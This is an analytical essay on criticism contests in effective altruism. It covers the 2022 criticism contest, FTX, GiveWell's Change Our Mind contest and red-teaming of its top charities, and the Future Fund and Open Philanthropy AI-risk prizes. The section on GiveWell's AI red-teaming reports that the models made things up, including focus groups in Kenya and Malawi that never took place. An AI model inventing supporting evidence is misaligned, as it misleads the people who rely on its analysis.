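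Elizabeth Van Nostrand's entry on vegan nutrition criticized the movement rather than any one organization. She argued that it encouraged people to give up animal products without warning them about the health risks. She already had a grant from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, when the judges announced her $1,000 prize, so the grant can't have been a result of the prize. It was for giving people nutritional tests, treating any deficiencies and testing them again. In an early update, five people had ordered tests and two had results. Only one of the two was vegan, and that person had a deficiency of the kind she expected. She recognized that one person was far too few to draw a conclusion from. The entry changed the mind of Gavin Leech, the judge who read 170 submissions and who had been vegan for ten years. He came to think that the movement had got its message wrong and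 had plausibly done some harm.

Leech named only two entries as the best at changing his mind, Étienne Fortier-Dubois's essay on aesthetics and Van Nostrand's entry. After reading the aesthetics essay, he wrote that he would never again call aesthetics frivolous, but he still didn't want to spend much money on it. The essay therefore reached rung two but not rung four. Both entries won only $1,000, even though the judges were supposed to care most about changed minds. Other judges may have been less moved than Leech.

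*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* won no prize, although Leech thought it deserved one. Its author had encountered the movement, decided not to join, and explained what was off-putting about its recruiters. Leech concluded that recruiters who promote the movement in general put off some of the people it most needs, so they should specialize in particular causes. He also thought the movement probably shouldn't send out untrained recruiters whose conclusions are decided in advance. Another panelist hoped the essay would lead to changes, and a commenter said it had changed their mind more than any other post on community building.

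The essay reached rung two with some readers, but no recruitment decision can be traced to it. Many local groups do the recruiting, so no single manager could have adopted the essay's advice for all of them. The worry also persisted. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* later argued that growth-centered approaches, including CEA's, were a big part of why the movement had become more ideological and less truth-seeking.

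### The bug tracker and the private submission

Leech announced an "EA Bug Tracker" to keep track of valid criticisms. Software teams use bug trackers to keep each reported fault on a list until someone fixes it or explains why they won't. He had noticed critics making the same points since 2011, perhaps because the movement was ignoring them, because the critics weren't reading each other, or because there were only a few common objections to make. A tracker would help to tell these explanations apart by showing whether an objection had been answered years ago or was still open.

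He posted a teaser, but it is unclear whether a working tracker followed. Listing the problems would have been easier than getting them fixed. A tracker works in a software company because a manager can assign a fault to a programmer, but nobody in effective altruism could assign a problem like "too few donors" to anyone.

The other follow-up measure was the judges' request that Sempere either report back on his private critique of an unnamed organization or publish it. The 12-month deadline fell in the autumn of 2023, and it is again unclear what happened. Outsiders would struggle to find out because the judges named neither the critique nor its target, so Sempere could have published it without readers connecting it to the prize. The organizers could have made the request more effective by holding back part of the $1,000 until he reported, or by asking the organization for a statement they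 could publish. The request did at least give the organization a reason to take the critique seriously, since Sempere might publish it.

### FTX and the entry on conflicts of interest

Soon after FTX collapsed in November 2022, people in the movement asked why this problem had not come up in a contest for finding the movement's faults. In comments on *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, a forum user proposed a prize for anyone who had submitted something like "FTX". The user added that if nobody had, the critiques had all missed the main risk that materialized that year, and perhaps the organizers should have run a forecasting contest.

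*The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* came closer than most entries to anticipating FTX's collapse. It argued that the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried could distort its judgment, and said that cryptocurrency was neither morally nor politically neutral. It also warned that friendship and prestige can bias people as money does. But it didn't predict fraud, as a reader who looked for the essay after the collapse acknowledged in its comments.

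Before the collapse, a commenter on the winners' announcement had asked more pointedly whether any of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering, and why the movement was so incurious about it. The commenter acknowledged that there might be a good explanation. Somebody replied with a link to the essay. The commenter then posted a harsher comment, which readers downvoted heavily, and deleted it out of what they later called "a bit of cowardice".

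If the judges had given the essay $5,000, more people would have read it, and 80,000 Hours might have added a note about its funding to its articles on Bankman-Fried. A cautious charity might have kept more cash in reserve. But the prize would not have exposed FTX's finances, which professional investors had also misjudged, and a few weeks was too little time to find other donors. To make much difference, someone would have had to make the argument well before the contest and persuade an organization to turn down or set aside money it badly wanted to spend.

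FTX's collapse is only weak evidence for the essay's central claim, because FTX would have failed whether or not its money had distorted the movement's judgment. The collapse did show how much was at stake.

A fairer test is to ask what a careful reader could have concluded in September 2022. Cryptocurrency fortunes can vanish without any fraud, and Bankman-Fried had said in public that he was willing to bet about five times the Kelly amount. The Kelly amount is the stake that makes a gambler's wealth grow fastest over a long run of favorable bets. In the usual approximation, someone who always stakes $c$ times that amount has a long-run growth rate proportional to

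$$c - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

This is 0.5 at the Kelly amount, zero at twice that amount, and −7.5 at five times. Someone who repeatedly bet this way would almost certainly lose nearly everything, even with the odds in his favor. He may not have meant it, but a movement that relied on his fortune had a reason to ask him, even without suspecting a crime.

After FTX collapsed, a panelist argued that members of the movement had identified these problems but had no good way to turn a warning into action. They could raise an issue, but then had to trust that the organizations had sound systems. The panelist wanted any inquiry to examine how organizations had handled concerns about Bankman-Fried given what they knew at the time, not just how things turned out. A less charitable commenter said such a contest could never find a movement's real problems, because clever people had already pointed them out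 and there were reasons nobody had accepted the criticism. At best, the commenter said, it might be worth $100,000 to get better write-ups of criticisms that the community already knew how to accept but hadn't finished acting on.

That description fits the response to the CEA review quite well. In the case of FTX, it gives the contest too little credit, because the contest attracted an essay on roughly the right subject and a panelist recommended it. Another commenter asked whether it had been anybody's job to consider what should change as a result of the entries, and the organizers never named anyone.

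The collapse of FTX changed stated beliefs more quickly than any contest entry had. William MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he had known that people worried about harmful misuse of the movement's ideas, but had thought this speculative and unlikely. He now thought he had probably been wrong. The sweeping criticism that the contest's harshest opponents had found missing also appeared in the press, without prize money. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, Táíwò and Stein pointed out that Bankman-Fried had chosen his career on MacAskill's advice so that he could give more away. They warned that the movement would become a playground for wealthy donors unless it changed course.

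### No second contest

The contest doesn't seem to have been held again. In March 2026, the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page still described a single contest. According to the Forum's history of posts filed under that heading, only one was added in the two years or so before December 2024.

One forum user, who had found the contest an effective way to get helpful criticism, asked whether there would be more prizes. Vaintrob and colleagues marked the contest as finished in October 2022, before FTX collapsed, so the user can't have been quite right to believe that it shut down because FTX funded it. FTX's failure did remove the obvious funder for another contest, but it doesn't explain why no other donor paid for one over the next three years, when the prizes had cost only $120,000.

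### Shallow and deep criticism

In January 2023, about ten anonymous authors calling themselves ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a very long essay. They described themselves as committed effective altruists and argued that the movement depended too heavily on a few donors, and that its decision-making was centralized, opaque and unaccountable. Their proposed reforms included a small experiment in letting more people help decide how to spend part of a fund.

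Their best-known claim, which they also posted separately as *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, was that the movement welcomes shallow criticism but resists deep criticism. Deep criticism, they said, often targets powerful people in the movement. It also tends to depart from the movement's broadly liberal and technocratic politics and to read as if an outsider had written it, so people take it as hostile. Their example was the entry on conflicts of interest.

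This definition counts criticism as deep partly because readers find it hostile, which makes it automatically true that readers receive deep criticism badly. Without that part, the claim is a more interesting prediction that criticism of powerful people will fare worse than equally good and equally polite criticism of something like a spreadsheet. One commenter asked for at least one high-quality deep critique that hadn't had a proper hearing, which is the evidence the claim needs. The conflict-of-interest entry is an awkward example. It lost, but a panelist recommended it, partly because it wasn't yet on the forum, so many members may never have seen it.

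Readers disagreed about the entry too. In a discussion with ConcernedEAs, one said it would have had more impact if it had spent less time on conflicts of interest in general and said outright that cryptocurrency was bad. Another replied that it had said exactly that. Either the entry was unclear or one of them hadn't read it closely, and critics often face both problems.

The best counter-evidence came from a critic who writes a blog called *Ineffective Altruism*. In a comment on *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, he said he was continually surprised by how receptive effective altruists were. They invited him to speak at their events because of the blog, and often read his criticisms to the end, preferring the dense ones. But he also said he had met pushback and had been frightened at times. His experience shows that an outspoken critic can get a hearing, but it is weaker evidence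 about critics who depend on the movement's funders for a salary. ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until somebody made a sacrifice to prove that deep criticism wouldn't damage careers.

Their essay drew emails from very prominent members of the movement within about a week, and the authors praised those members' willingness to discuss concrete actions. Young (2023), in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, proposed listing every suggested reform for forum users to vote on. He reasoned that a core group governs the movement, and that anyone who wants change should give that group less to read and a clear signal of what the community wants. His advice was practical, but it rather supported the essay's complaint about who decides. The emails put the essay on rung one, but no reform can be confidently credited to it. FTX's collapse had just given the movement's leaders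 much stronger reasons to reconsider their governance, so even a reform on the essay's list might have happened without the essay.

### Could criticism work without leaving a trace?

Leech argued that deep criticism seems to achieve nothing because it takes about three years to work, and by then readers have forgotten the essay. He cited Holden Karnofsky as someone who had changed his mind about fundamentals. Karnofsky once thought that critics should concentrate on the community because the core ideas were solid, but he later came to doubt this. The example shows that a leading figure can reconsider the foundations, but not that critical essays were responsible. Karnofsky also described his change of mind in public, which makes it a poor example of a change that goes unnoticed.

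Leech's theory and the claim that the movement resists deep criticism both predict no visible effect for the first few months. Leech's theory also predicts that people who read the deep entries in 2022 would be thinking differently by late 2025, while the other claim predicts that they would think much as they did before.

It is difficult to tell whether the essay changed readers' minds. According to the theory, readers won't remember what changed their minds, so asking them is useless. FTX or three years of other reading and conversation might also explain any shift in their views. If there has been no shift, a defender of the theory can say that the essay needs another year. Readers also chose what to read, and those who finished a long attack on utilitarianism may already have been drifting away from it.

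A proper test would have started before the contest. The organizers could have asked several hundred volunteers how likely they thought various claims were, assigned them essays at random, and asked again three years later. Suppose 20% of people would adopt a view within three years without reading an essay, and 30% would after reading one. That would be an impressive effect, but detecting it by the usual statistical standards would take about 290 people in each group, and the contest had a panel of eleven. It would also have helped to choose essays unrelated to donors or governance, such as Lukas Gloor's on population ethics, because the collapse of FTX gave nobody a new reason to change their mind about those subjects.

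## GiveWell's prize contest and its review of its own top charities

The effects of criticism are easier to see at GiveWell, which uses public spreadsheets to estimate and compare how much good charities do per dollar. If GiveWell accepts a criticism, it changes an estimate. It expresses the estimates as multiples of the good done by giving cash directly to poor households, so a program rated 10x is estimated to do ten times as much good per dollar.

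### The deworming critique

In July 2022, Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, criticized GiveWell's estimate for deworming. Deworming programs give children pills against parasitic worms, and GiveWell relied on a trial in which treated children earned more as adults. GiveWell assumed this advantage stayed constant over time, but the three researchers argued that it decays.

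Decay matters because the benefit is spread over decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treated child earns an extra $100 a year for 40 years, and that GiveWell discounts later income at 4% a year. A constant gain is then worth about $2,060 at the start. If the gain shrinks by 2% a year, it is worth about $1,570, which is 24% less. This assumes that $100 is the gain in the first year. If researchers measured the $100 ten years in, the earlier gains must have been larger, and the total is only about 7% less than with a constant gain.

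GiveWell expected the critique to lower its deworming estimate by 10% to 30%, and roughly estimated that this would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. In December 2022, GiveWell gave the institute $20,000. The critique reached rung three of the ladder because it changed an analysis. Whether it reached rung four is less certain, because GiveWell didn't name a grant that it canceled or reduced. The critique came before the prize and helped inspire GiveWell to hold a contest, so the prize can't have prompted it.

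### The Change Our Mind Contest

GiveWell announced the Change Our Mind Contest in September 2022, the month the effective altruism contest closed. Entrants had to criticize one of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses and propose a change that could materially affect the result. These rules gave entrants little opportunity to argue that charities shouldn't be ranked this way at all, but they could still argue about values. Two of the prizewinning entries challenged GiveWell's moral weights, the numbers it uses to compare benefits such as saving a life and raising an income.

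Forty-nine entries qualified. Two won $20,000 each, eight won $5,000 each, and the other 39 received $500 each for taking part. These awards and the payment to the Happier Lives Institute total $119,500, almost exactly what the effective altruism contest had divided among 31 entries.

The main difference from the effective altruism contest, which had nobody to process the suggestions, was that GiveWell gave a researcher this job. The researcher read all 49 entries, extracted 100 separate suggestions and logged them in a dashboard, noting whether GiveWell planned further work on each and how urgent it was. GiveWell doesn't seem to have published how many of the 100 it adopted.

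GiveWell thought the entries might lead it to move money between programs, but were unlikely to lead it to add or remove a recommended charity.

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present shared first place for examining GiveWell's estimates for water chlorination, including the Dispensers for Safe Water program. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), by a statistician who had worked on the evidence, describes a meta-analysis of 15 trials in which safe water reduced deaths among children under five by 30% on average. GiveWell found effects on this scale hard to believe, so it set a "plausibility cap", the largest effect it considered credible, and used the cap whenever the trials implied a larger effect. The Romers proposed replacing the cap with a formal Bayesian method that would combine the trial results with a prior expectation. They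 also asked GiveWell to include a trial it had left out, revise the ages at which it assumed deaths were averted, and check a calculation they thought contained an error.

GiveWell agreed to consider the Bayesian method and thought the error was probably real, though small. It refused to include the missing trial, partly because the result was implausible and would have moved the average a lot. This is a defensible judgment, but critics will rarely persuade an institution to include a study it has excluded for its results. GiveWell expected the entry to change its overall estimate for the dispensers by very roughly 5% to 10%.

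Some entrants raised problems that GiveWell had already fixed internally but not in its public documents. The Romers criticized its method for estimating medical savings, which it had already replaced. Several others questioned a confusing calculation of malaria deaths, which it had corrected months earlier. Critics who work from public documents will always run this risk. GiveWell acknowledged that its presentation had misled people.

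An entry on iron fortification prompted GiveWell to look into how common iron deficiency anemia is in India, though GiveWell didn't expect its view of the program to change much. The issue came up again when GiveWell later reviewed its iron grants and listed insufficient attention to the burden of anemia as a problem.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

Noah Haber shared first place for arguing that if GiveWell always funds the programs with the highest cost-effectiveness estimates, it will tend to pick programs whose estimates are too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

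Imagine that one program has a true value of 10 and that GiveWell has measured it perfectly. It competes with ten programs that are each worth 8, but whose estimates are noisy, with a standard deviation of 4. Any one of the ten has about a 69% chance of an estimate below 10. The good program wins only if all ten fall below it, so the chance of choosing a worse program is

$$1 - 0.691^{10} \approx 0.975$$

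On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 14. GiveWell would expect a value of 14, get 8, and pass over an option worth 10. The mistake comes from choosing the highest estimate, even though each estimate in this example is unbiased.

Haber proposed that GiveWell run many simulations of its model to get a range of possible values for each program, then rank programs by a cautious figure such as the 20th percentile. In the example, this lowers each noisy estimate by about 3.4 points, which helps, but GiveWell would still choose a worse program about 61% of the time.

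Another remedy is to move noisy estimates toward the value expected beforehand. If GiveWell correctly guessed that programs of this kind are worth around 8, and moved each noisy estimate four-fifths of the way there, it would choose wrongly only about 6% of the time. If it guessed 12 instead, it would almost always choose wrongly. This remedy therefore works much better than Haber's when the guess is accurate, but it is useless when the guess is far off.

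A reader of Haber's entry, *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, objected that programs may not be so closely matched. If a few are many times better than the rest, noise in the estimates is less likely to obscure them. That is true, but less reassuring for choices between programs near GiveWell's funding threshold, which may be quite similar.

### What GiveWell adopted on uncertainty

GiveWell replied a year later in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. Adam Salisbury, a senior research associate, rejected the idea of ranking programs by a lower bound. He argued that GiveWell already discounts doubtful evidence before putting it into the model. For example, it counts only 13% of the income gain from the deworming trial, because nobody has replicated the result and the gain seems too large. Ranking deworming by a lower bound would discount it again for the same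 weakness.

Salisbury did accept a smaller part of the criticism. GiveWell would provide 25th and 75th percentiles for the main inputs in its models, and for some programs it would run simulations to get a range for the final estimate. In his example, a campaign to distribute insecticide-treated bed nets in Uganda, the best guess was 18x and the middle half of the simulated results ran from 7x to 27x. GiveWell would still rank programs by the best guess, so he didn't expect large shifts in its grants.

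GiveWell added ranges for inputs first and postponed those for final estimates after difficulties with the full simulations. For example, GiveWell's *Lookback*, a September 2025 review of its largest dispenser grant, puts the program's cost-effectiveness at about 5x, with a range of about 4x to 6x when only the effect on child deaths varies. Ranges like this can make an estimate look firmer than it is, because all the other inputs stay at their best guesses.

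The contest entry *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argued that accounting for uncertainty more fully could lower the ranking of New Incentives, a charity that pays caregivers in Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated, and so change where money goes.

Salisbury's defense was sound in principle, but it depended on GiveWell having been skeptical about its inputs, and he gave examples where it hadn't. Its model cut the benefit of bed nets by 59% in Chad because of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but by only 14% in neighboring Nigeria. He thought that most of this difference was noise in the test results and that GiveWell might be sending too little money to Chad. (One of the $5,000 prizes had gone to Isobel Phillips for an entry about insecticide resistance.)

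Salisbury was more comfortable with the data on disease burden, meaning how many people die of each cause in each place. GiveWell took most of these figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center that models deaths around the world. He described them as "quite far-removed from noisy survey data", since IHME's models had already smoothed them. But he said GiveWell shouldn't take them at face value and planned to look at them again. These figures mattered more than any other input GiveWell corrected over the next year.

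### The 2023 red team

Between August and November 2023, GiveWell looked for flaws in the case for its four top charities. Besides New Incentives, these were Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive malaria drugs during the rainy season; the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets; and Helen Keller Intl, which provides vitamin A supplements. The four charities had received more than $1 billion on GiveWell's recommendation.

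According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), about five researchers, most of whom hadn't worked much on these programs, spent two weeks full-time on each charity. Another five to seven colleagues who knew the programs better answered questions and assessed the arguments. GiveWell also asked one to four outside experts per charity to write down which of its assumptions looked wrong. The core team's work comes to about 40 person-weeks, or perhaps 1,600 hours. That is around 2% of the 70,000 hours GiveWell says its researchers work in a year.

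The team found nothing that significantly undermined any of the four charities. It listed four mistakes that GiveWell should already have caught and ten issues that GiveWell had known about but set aside. GiveWell then forecast that fixing them would lead to $5 million to $40 million in 2024 grants that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevent $5 million to $40 million that it would have made, out of about $325 million. This was an unusually clear commitment, although the range was wide and GiveWell didn't publish it until September.

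In December 2025, GiveWell estimated in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that the red team had led to about $37 million in new grants, or about 11% of the year's total of about $340 million, and had prevented about $20 million in grants. Both dollar figures fall within the forecast. Adding them would exaggerate the effect, because money that GiveWell doesn't spend on one grant is available for another.

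| Issue | What GiveWell changed | Reported effect on grants |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on one source for disease burden | Now compares several sources | About $34 million added, $14 million prevented |
| Too little contact with outside experts | About 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 | About $1 million added, $4 million prevented |
| Ignoring nets that people get elsewhere | Cut cost-effectiveness of nets by 20–25% | None |
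| Ignoring what happens when vaccination payments stop | Cut New Incentives' estimate by 10–30% in possible new states | Expansion somewhat less likely |
| Models inconsistent with each other | Made long-term income benefits more similar across charities | None |
| Weak follow-up on monitoring and cost data | Checked some doubtful figures, asked for better surveys | None |

Corrections that changed no grants could still be useful. GiveWell learned, for example, that the net programs still looked worth funding after losing up to a quarter of their estimated value. The team also got the direction of one error wrong. It had suspected that GiveWell overestimated New Incentives by about 10%, because vaccination rates were rising without the program. When a newer survey showed weaker growth, GiveWell raised its estimates by 8% to 20%.

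### Chad and Anambra

The red team compared IHME's figures with those of a United Nations group that estimates child mortality. The UN figure for malaria deaths among young children in Chad was about 2.5 times IHME's. In Guinea the two nearly agreed, and in Uganda the UN figure was less than half of IHME's. GiveWell therefore couldn't correct its data with a single adjustment and had to look at each place separately.

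After giving the UN figures some weight, GiveWell raised its estimate of malaria mortality in Chad by about 70%, close to a simple average of the two sources. It then granted $25 million for nets and $3 million for preventive malaria drugs. It thinks it would not otherwise have made either grant. Not long before, it had been paying to wind down a malaria drug program in Chad.

In Anambra, a state in southern Nigeria, GiveWell made the opposite mistake. It concluded that it had overestimated the burden of disease and decided not to renew a $20 million campaign to distribute nets. This resembles Haber's problem, in which a program gets funded because an estimate came out too high. Ranking programs by a cautious lower bound would not have prevented the error in Chad, where GiveWell passed over a program because an estimate came out too low.

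GiveWell counts only $14 million of prevented grants under disease burden, though the Anambra campaign alone was worth $20 million. According to the footnotes, each total includes only the share of a decision that GiveWell credits to the red team. For example, a declined $10 million grant counts as $7 million if the red team deserves 70% of the credit. The red team's share for Anambra was also 70% if that was the only prevented grant under this heading, and lower if there were others.

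The same check gives a different result for the new grants. The two Chad grants total $28 million, and a $5 million renewal in Cameroon, which also depended on revised death rates, brings the sum to $33 million. GiveWell counts about $34 million. Unless that figure includes smaller grants it didn't name, GiveWell must have given the red team nearly all the credit for the Chad and Cameroon grants.

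### How much to trust the count

Giving the red team nearly full credit looks generous, because Salisbury's reply on uncertainty, which the contest had prompted, also promised to revisit IHME's figures. GiveWell might therefore have corrected the figures for Chad without a red team. But the red team had just finished, and it is equally possible that its work led to that promise. If something else deserves half the credit for the disease burden grants, the $37 million falls to about $20 million. GiveWell acknowledged that attributing decisions this way is hard, and it deserves praise for publishing its method in enough detail for others to dispute.

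The total also depends on very few decisions. The net grant in Chad accounts for about two-thirds of the funding added, and Anambra for up to 70% of the funding prevented. If the red team had looked at other countries, or had not compared IHME's figures with the UN's, the total would have been a small fraction of this. A similar exercise at another funder could easily find nothing, or something much bigger.

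A changed decision isn't always a better one, either. Nobody knows the true number of malaria deaths in Chad. If IHME was right, the red team persuaded GiveWell to move $28 million to a place that needed it less. Using both sources is still the better policy, since GiveWell had no good reason to trust one of them completely, but the amount of money moved doesn't measure how many more lives it saved.

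The count may be too low because it stops with the grants of 2024. GiveWell now has written guidance on combining sources of disease-burden data, which presumably affected some of the $418 million it approved across 131 grants in 2025. The guidance is a new rule, which puts the red team on rung five, though a rule about data is a much smaller change than changing who makes the decisions.

Staff did most of this work. GiveWell combined the outside experts' comments with its own findings, so readers can't always tell who found what. But it credits recent conversations with outsiders for showing that its nets wear out sooner than it had assumed, and that families get more nets through clinics than it had thought. The second point led to a large correction, the 20–25% cut that changed no grant. GiveWell had been relying on trials from the 1980s and 1990s, in which only 5% to 10% of people had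 nets without a campaign. It now thinks about 25% to 30% of young children would use a net without one.

Outsiders also found things the red team had missed. After the red team finished, someone told GiveWell that the main review of vitamin A trials showed signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may never have been published. The clearest case of an outsider changing a decision didn't involve a prize. GiveWell dropped plans for a grant of about $10 million related to HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer, after a conversation with another funder at a conference.

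### AI as a critic

GiveWell can't spend 40 person-weeks on everything it funds, so between May and September 2025 it tested whether AI models could supply some of the criticism. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), a model first summarized the academic literature on a program. A model then read the summary and GiveWell's own research, came up with 20 to 30 possible criticisms, checked whether GiveWell had already dealt with them, and kept the best 15 or so. Researchers read the results. The process took about 75 minutes of human time per program.

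GiveWell's team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro as critics of six areas of its grantmaking, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. About 85% of the criticisms either misunderstood GiveWell's work or were unlikely to affect its conclusions. The models also made things up. One raised a reasonable worry, that giving out free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but supported it with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place.

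Some of the remaining 15% was good. One model-generated criticism about treatment for malnourished children was that programs weigh them at their worst and again when they have improved, so some of the apparent recovery would have happened without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. A model also found studies on syphilis that GiveWell's researchers hadn't read. The models rarely found anything new about bed nets, which GiveWell has studied for years.

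GiveWell was encouraged that some of the models' criticisms matched ones its staff had already made but hadn't shown the models. A reader of its forum post about the trial objected that the models might have seen these points in their training data. GiveWell replied that it hadn't published its staff's criticisms, which answers most of the objection, although someone else could have published the same points. The reader also asked whether researchers might have done better to spend the time reading the literature. GiveWell hadn't made a rigorous comparison, but guessed that AI was worth the time for less familiar programs and not for bed nets.

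GiveWell didn't expect the criticisms to cause major changes in its grants. By December 2025, its informal impression was that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, double the earlier rate, and it expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. The earlier figure of 85% irrelevant describes the models of mid-2025 and isn't a reliable guide to later ones.

### What the water contest entry couldn't see

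Dispensers for Safe Water shows the limits of criticizing a cost-effectiveness model. The charity Evidence Action runs the program, which installs tanks of chlorine beside shared wells and springs so that people can add a dose to their buckets as they collect water. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million for the program, which it estimated to be 7 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. When the Romers won their prize that December, GiveWell thought their corrections would change its estimate by 5% to 10%.

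In March 2024, researchers running a separate study in Kenya reported that far fewer people were chlorinating their water than Evidence Action's monitoring suggested. Evidence Action did a follow-up survey and estimated that about 40% fewer people in Kenya used the dispensers than it had believed. GiveWell had already decided not to renew the Kenyan part of the grant, mainly because its funding threshold had risen, so the new data had little to do with that decision.

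The data raised the question of whether Malawi and Uganda had the same problem. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action* describes grants of about $926,000 for independent household surveys in the two countries. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026, the surveys found roughly 2 million people using the dispensers instead of the 5 million GiveWell had expected. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* puts the shortfall against the charity's own monitoring at about 70%. If costs stay the same and benefits depend on the number of users, these losses are at least six times the change GiveWell expected from the contest entry.

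GiveWell didn't renew its support in either country. Evidence Action is closing its dispenser program in Malawi and keeping 55% of it in Uganda.

No contest entrant could have found this error by reading GiveWell's spreadsheets, because the number of users was one of the inputs. The error arose in the villages, where Evidence Action's own staff tested the water by matching its color to a wheel, which leaves room for judgment. They also chose households from lists drawn up by volunteers who promoted the dispensers, and people who had stopped using chlorine or had never started tended not to be on those lists. An entrant could have argued in general terms that GiveWell should trust a charity's figures about itself less. But GiveWell had already taken off about 10% for this reason, and it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that the right reduction was 60% or 70% without collecting data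 in the villages.

The red team gets some indirect credit. It didn't review the dispenser program, but one of its ten lesser issues was that GiveWell rarely checked charities' coverage figures against outside sources, and GiveWell lists the surveys in Malawi and Uganda as progress on that issue. The Kenyan data would probably have prompted the surveys anyway. The decision also came too late for the count of 2024 grants, so the $20 million includes none of its value.

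The surveys cost nearly eight times as much as the contest. They answered a question the contest hadn't covered, and GiveWell has paid for external surveys in all its recent safe water grants.

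## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI risk

GiveWell could use a spreadsheet to trace how a criticism affected a grant. Funders who work on AI risk can't do this as easily, because their grants depend on judgments such as how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. In September 2022, the Future Fund tried to make those judgments easier to criticize. It published three probabilities and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change one of them by a large enough amount.

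### The Future Fund's offer

Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgment calls that outsiders hadn't examined enough. He thought it quite possible that the whole concern was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning which was true would change how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

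All three probabilities concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fund defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world as much as such AI would.

| Claim | Stated probability | New probability that wins $500,000 | New probability that wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the start of 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
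| AGI arrives by the start of 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

An entry could also win $200,000 as the best reference work or the best critique on one of these questions, even if it didn't move a probability past a threshold. The fund promised at least six smaller prizes of $15,000 or $50,000, though it might award fewer if somebody won a large one.

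Beckstead recognized that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. He arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, to read some entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. This was a good safeguard that the 2022 criticism contest lacked.

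FTX collapsed before the December 23 deadline for entries. Beckstead, who had resigned with the rest of the fund's staff, added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Some people had already written their entries. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists essays by Katja Grace, who set out counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk, and by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI would change the world without taking it over.

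### Paying for movement

When an institution publishes a probability before it reads any criticism, outsiders can later see whether and how far it moved. If Beckstead had gone from 15% in September to 6% in January, his analysis would have changed, which is rung three of the ladder. The thresholds also gave some reason to expect a rung-four change, because the fund had picked values that it thought would significantly alter its thinking.

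One weakness is that nobody could have checked Beckstead's report of his own beliefs, such as a claim that an essay had left him at 15%. The probabilities were his own and didn't necessarily represent his team's, and a commenter thought it strange to offer so much money for changing one person's mind. Events outside the competition could also have changed his forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the competition would still have been open. If Beckstead's forecast had moved that December, it would have been hard to tell how much of the change came from the entries.

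Paying for crossing a threshold can reward equally strong essays unequally. Suppose two essays are each strong enough to divide the odds of catastrophe by 1.6. The first lowers Beckstead's estimate from 15% to about 10% and doesn't reach a threshold. The second lowers it from there to about 6.5% and earns $500,000. The fund reserved the right to split prizes and to pay for intermediate changes, which would have reduced this problem. One commenter proposed a fixed payment per unit of evidence instead. Another replied that moving a belief a tenth of the way to a threshold should be worth only about a hundredth as much as moving it all the way. That is right if losses grow with the square of the error, as they often do, because a slightly wrong budget does nearly as much good as the ideal one.

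The thresholds also favored skeptics, perhaps by accident. Either of two changes to Beckstead's probability would have earned $1.5 million, but lowering it from 15% to 3% meant dividing the odds by about 5.7, while raising it to 75% meant multiplying them by 17. Entrants who knew of good evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out the evidence for one side.

The most important limitation of the threshold prizes is that a funder's best decision can change while its probabilities stay the same. A commenter gave two examples, an argument that nobody can do much about AI risk and an argument that some other risk is more urgent. Either could justify moving most of the fund's AI money elsewhere, but neither seemed to qualify for a threshold prize.

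### Open Philanthropy's replacement

In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, posted on November 21, 2022, Jason Schukraft said that Open Philanthropy would hold its own contest, partly so that work on the Future Fund's contest wouldn't go to waste. An entrant called porby replied that he would almost certainly not have written his essay without a financial incentive, and that he had written it on top of his usual AI safety work. His account suggests that the money offered prompted at least some criticism that nobody would have written for free. He had also noticed that a different prize gave him an incentive to withhold information so that his entry would look more original.

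Open Philanthropy (2023) accepted essays first published since September 23, 2022. Each essay had to address either how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043, or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Six winners would share $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

The judges were anonymous employees of Open Philanthropy. Their estimates ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The rules described four ways in which an essay could inform a judge:

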